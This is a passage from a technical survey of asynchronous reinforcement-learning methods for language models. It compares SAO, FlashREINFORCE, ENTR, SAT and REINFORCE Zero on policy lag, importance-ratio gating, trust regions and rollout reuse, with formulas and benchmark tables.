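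Hou and colleagues also ran a writing task that comes closer to human preferences. A language model judged each text, and the reward was 1 only if both the quality and the style were acceptable. The favoured style changed twice during training. SAO recovered from each change faster than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because that average still reflected the old preference. They caution that their conclusions may not apply to ordinary RLHF.

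### One rollout per prompt without a critic

FlashREINFORCE, from Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA, also samples one rollout per prompt but has no critic. Its baseline is the average reward of the whole batch, usually 128 rollouts, each from a different prompt. This seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that a simple average barely improved the model.

The way the loss treats length may explain the difference. If every token in the batch counts equally, an answer's influence grows with its length. With rewards $R$, lengths $T$ and mean length $\bar T$, the total weight of the advantages is then

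$$\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)\,T_i}{\sum_i T_i}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,T)}{\bar T}.$$

Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives longer rollouts more weight. If a correct answer of 100 tokens has an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one of 300 tokens has an advantage of −0.5, the average per token is −0.25. The batch as a whole then pushes probabilities down, although the two advantages sum to zero. FlashREINFORCE averages within each rollout first, so every rollout counts equally and the total stays at zero.

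Hu and colleagues tested this by continuing a tool-use run from the same checkpoint with each kind of average. After about 150 updates with equally weighted tokens, the mean answer length had grown from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and 45.3% of answers hit the length limit. With equally weighted rollouts, the length hardly changed. Hou and colleagues wrote their objective as an average over tokens, which may be one reason their version without a critic did poorly.

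The other part of FlashREINFORCE is a gate that drops whole rollouts. For each token, let $p$ be its probability under the behaviour policy and $q$ its probability under the learner. The gate averages

$$d=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

over the rollout and rejects the rollout if the result exceeds a threshold. This is the KL divergence when one treats all the other tokens as a single alternative. In the two-token example it is 0.044 for both A and B, whereas the importance ratios were 1.125 and 0.5. If a rare token goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10 but $d$ is only 0.0007, because little probability has moved.

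In the 6,000-update run at a lag of four, the gated version reached 33.7% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 30.6% for the ungated version, which did not collapse but stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Applying the same measure to single tokens was worse. In a test on another small model, token masking collapsed near update 1,200, while the rollout gate was still stable at 2,160. Hou and colleagues' token-masked runs lasted around a thousand steps, too short to rule out a similar late failure.

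The rollout gate also has to suit how stale the data is. In earlier runs, Hu and colleagues limited the geometric mean of an answer's ratios to between 0.999 and 1.001. That range rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. GSPO's published range is even narrower.

Giving up groups barely affected performance in a matched test. Over about 3,900 updates, training on 128 prompts with one rollout each scored within half a point of training on 32 prompts with four each. On a 30-billion-parameter model using Python, FlashREINFORCE at a lag of eight averaged 67.1% after 800 updates, while GRPO at a lag of one averaged 60.3%. This comparison shows that a lag of eight did not severely hurt performance, but the two methods differ in several ways, so it does not show that any one component caused the difference. All of these experiments used verifiable rewards.

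### Trust regions that adapt to the data

PPO applies the same clipping range to every token. Two methods from 2026 set a separate limit for each token, using its entropy or its measured mismatch.

Zhao and colleagues use entropy. They found that log ratios are usually larger where the model is uncertain, so a fixed limit removes many ordinary tokens at those positions. The exception is a position where the model is almost certain but the sampler happens to draw a very unlikely token. If the training software gives that token a probability of 0.0001 and the inference software gives it 0.0003, the absolute difference is tiny, yet the ratio is one third. Their method, the Entropy-Normalized Trust Region (ENTR), keeps a token only if

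$$\frac{(\log\rho_t)^2}{H_t+\epsilon}\le\tau,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the behaviour policy at that position, $\tau$ sets the overall strictness and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\tau=1$ and $\epsilon$ close to zero, an entropy of 1 allows ratios from 0.37 to 2.72, while an entropy of 0.01 allows only 0.90 to 1.11.

The next table compares ENTR with synchronous GRPO and with other rules for dropping tokens in asynchronous training. KPop uses a measure similar to the one in FlashREINFORCE's gate, but applies it to single tokens. The search column averages seven test sets, and the AIME column averages three. All these tasks have checkable answers.

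| Method | Search | BrowseComp-Plus | AIME | GSM8K with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, synchronous | 36.2 | 38.6 | 17.5 | 96.1 |
| GRPO, asynchronous | 30.9 | 28.9 | 13.6 | 60.7 |
| IcePop | 32.3 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 65.0 |
| KPop | 33.0 | 34.9 | 16.2 | 70.5 |
| M2PO | 34.1 | 33.7 | 16.3 | 95.3 |
| ENTR | 35.7 | 37.3 | 17.0 | 95.7 |

Going asynchronous without a suitable correction lowered GRPO's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, by almost 10 points. ENTR recovered more than 8 of those points and ran each step 2.6 times faster than synchronous GRPO. It also trained stably at a lag of 30 updates. Only the rule for accepting tokens differed between the asynchronous runs, so the comparison is a fair test of that rule. It does not establish Zhao and colleagues' explanation that large ratios at uncertain positions reflect useful exploration.

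Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the mismatch itself in *Stale but Stable*. They first measured how lag affects an existing method on a 30-billion-parameter model. Its score on a mathematics benchmark stayed near 0.30 with a lag of one. With a lag of eight, the score rose to about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449, so a shorter experiment would have favoured the run with the longer lag.

Their method, the Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), leaves the clipping range alone for the 90% of tokens whose log ratios are closest to zero. For the rest, it multiplies the distance between 1 and the clipping limit by

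$$\frac{1}{1+(u/q)^2},$$

where $u$ is the size of the token's log ratio and $q$ is the cut-off for the top 10% of the batch. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and a good token has a ratio of 1.16. The upper limit falls from 1.2 to 1.06, so SAT drops a token that PPO would have kept. Bad tokens that have become more probable keep their gradients, as in PPO.

Because $q$ depends on the batch, SAT responds to how unusual a token is within its batch, not to how stale it is. In a nearly on-policy batch with $q=0.001$, a good token with a ratio of only 1.01 would lose its gradient, but the same token would keep its gradient in a much staler batch.

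Combined with GSPO and routing replay, SAT reached 35.8% on AIME 2024 at a lag of one and 34.8% at a lag of eight. These are the best scores during training, on 30 problems with eight answers each. The score at a lag of eight is close to the peak that the unadapted method reached before it collapsed, so a score that held to the end of a long run would be better evidence of stability.

### Whether aligned software makes the limits unnecessary

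Masks and gates may be needed only because the two programs produce different results. REINFORCE Zero, a November 2026 method from NVIDIA and Inferact, tests this by combining aligned kernels with plain token ratios, without clipping or rejecting samples. Its lead author, Jian Hu, also led the work on FlashREINFORCE, which needed a gate.

According to Shen and colleagues, policy lag changes token probabilities smoothly, so importance ratios can correct for it, whereas kernel mismatch fluctuates and its effects persist despite the ratios. In principle the ratio $\pi/\mu$ accounts for both, but a numerical fault can give a token an enormous ratio, and that token can dominate an update unless the ratio is capped.

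After the mismatch was removed, training remained stable for 20,000 updates. It also worked at lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics and at a lag of 64 on tool use, both of which usually have verifiable rewards. Training-step throughput was 2.40 times that of synchronous training. Shen and colleagues list these results separately, so they may not all come from the same run.

The synchronous baseline also used aligned kernels, so the reported speed-up is somewhat larger than a developer switching from ordinary software would see. If alignment lengthened each step by 25%, as it did in Jiang's system, the gain over ordinary synchronous training would be about 1.9 times. With the faster aligned kernels of late 2026, the gain would be closer to the reported speed-up.

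These results are strong evidence that training at moderate lag does not require clipping. A limit may still be needed at higher lag, because the prefixes and continuations come from an older policy. Hu and colleagues' bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the total drift over an answer. Better engineering therefore probably raises the lag at which a limit becomes necessary.

Nobody has found where that point lies, and the number of updates is a poor way to locate it. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, 64 updates may move the model no further than six or seven at $10^{-6}$. Studies that report only the lag in updates are therefore hard to compare. Measured divergence between the learner and the behaviour policy would be a better scale.

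FlashREINFORCE also shows that the effects of a missing limit can take a long time to appear. At a lag of eight on the 30-billion-parameter model, versions with and without the gate performed about equally well after 1,000 updates. A useful experiment would run REINFORCE Zero at increasing lags, with and without a gate, for several thousand updates each. Another would test ENTR with aligned kernels. If Zhao and colleagues are right that numerical mismatch produces the outliers at low entropy, aligned kernels should remove most of them, and ENTR should help less.

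Some developers can't make their rollout and training software match, especially when they generate rollouts in low precision or on different chips. Marek and Ryabinin's results suggest combining score centering with importance weights in that case. A developer who uses a learned reward model still has to limit how far the model moves in total from its starting point, because exact importance ratios do not correct errors in the reward.

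### When reusing old rollouts stops paying

Reusing rollouts allows more updates per rollout, but the data is less fresh. Suppose generating a batch takes 60 seconds and each training pass over it takes 20 seconds. Suppose also that the first pass improves the model by one unit, and each later pass improves it by 60% as much as the one before.

| Passes | Total gain | Time | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
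| 1 | 1.00 | 80 s | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 100 s | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 120 s | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 140 s | 0.93 |

Here three passes are best. If other machines generate the rollouts, the best number depends on how often they deliver a new batch. With a new batch every 20 seconds, the learner should use each one only once, since a repeat would replace a more useful pass over fresh data. With one every 60 seconds, the learner would be idle for 40 seconds after its first pass, so it can make two more without slowing training. Reuse therefore helps mainly when generation is the bottleneck.

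Noukhovitch and colleagues tested data reuse with a learned reward. Updating their smaller models repeatedly on the same batch gave better results for a given number of rollouts. But the models moved further from their starting point to reach the same quality, which makes over-optimisation of the reward model more likely.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of lag without reuse by comparing two versions of FlashREINFORCE. The first collected 128 rollouts for each update. The second collected 512 at once and split them into four updates, so the last three updates used data that were one to three updates older. After 800 updates on mathematics with verifiable rewards, the first averaged 28.5% on three benchmarks and the second 26.8%. The difference is modest, but a second pass over the same data would add at least as much lag.

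FlashREINFORCE discards each batch after one update, yet it needed relatively few rollouts. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 38.0% on five benchmarks after 256,000 rollouts, while a published synchronous GRPO run averaged 36.3% after 512,000. The runs came from different teams and used different training software, so this isn't a controlled test of reuse. OAPL trained for hundreds of updates on a fixed set of rollouts, but its loss keeps the learner close to the policy that generated them.

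A trainer can also use the effective sample size to decide when to stop reusing a batch, since it falls as the learner moves away from the policy that generated the data. In the example above, another pass over an old batch takes 20 seconds and a new batch takes 80, so the old batch is not worth reusing once its effective sample size drops below about a quarter of a new one's. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because the learner could reuse the new batch too.

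### How the main methods compare

The table lists how many forward passes and networks each method adds to the learner, assuming that the inference software records the probability of every sampled token. A KL penalty towards a frozen reference adds one forward pass and one network, as does a learned reward model. The lag given for each method is the largest at which it has trained well in the studies covered here, and most of these figures come from tasks with verifiable rewards. A low figure often means that nobody has tested a larger lag.

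| Method | Extra forward passes | Extra networks | Settings to tune | Tolerated lag | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | Old policy and critic | Critic | Clip range, two $\lambda$ values, critic's learning rate | 7 with human preferences; 64 with COPC's correction | Long use in RLHF; one study of the correction |
| GRPO, DAPO | Old policy, or none with bypass | None | Clip limits, group size | About 15 | Strong; large losses at lags above 30 |
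| GSPO | Old policy, or none with bypass | None | Clip limits, group size | About 15 | Conflicting reports on stability |
| Decoupled PPO | Anchor policy | None required | Clip range, cap on the outer weight | About 64 | Mixed results across six tasks |
| CISPO | None | None | One cap | 64–79 | Strong; several comparisons, one very large |
| MinPRO | None | None | One cap | 256–271 | One study |
| Score centering with capped ratios | None, but stores extra probabilities | None | Number stored, cap, optional KL coefficient | About 64 | Two studies, with uneven results |
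| OAPL | None | None | Two KL coefficients, synchronisation interval | About 400 | A few studies |
| Online DPO | Reference policy | Reference policy | KL coefficient | About 10 | Tested on preference tasks; unstable at 100 |
| SAO | Critic | Critic | Two mask limits, several for the critic | Not reported | One study of one model size |
| FlashREINFORCE | None | None | One threshold | 8 | One study with long runs |
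| ENTR, SAT | None | None | Clip limits and one or two more | 30 for ENTR, 8 for SAT | One study each |
| REINFORCE Zero | None, but needs aligned kernels | None | None beyond the usual ones | 64 | One study with very long runs |
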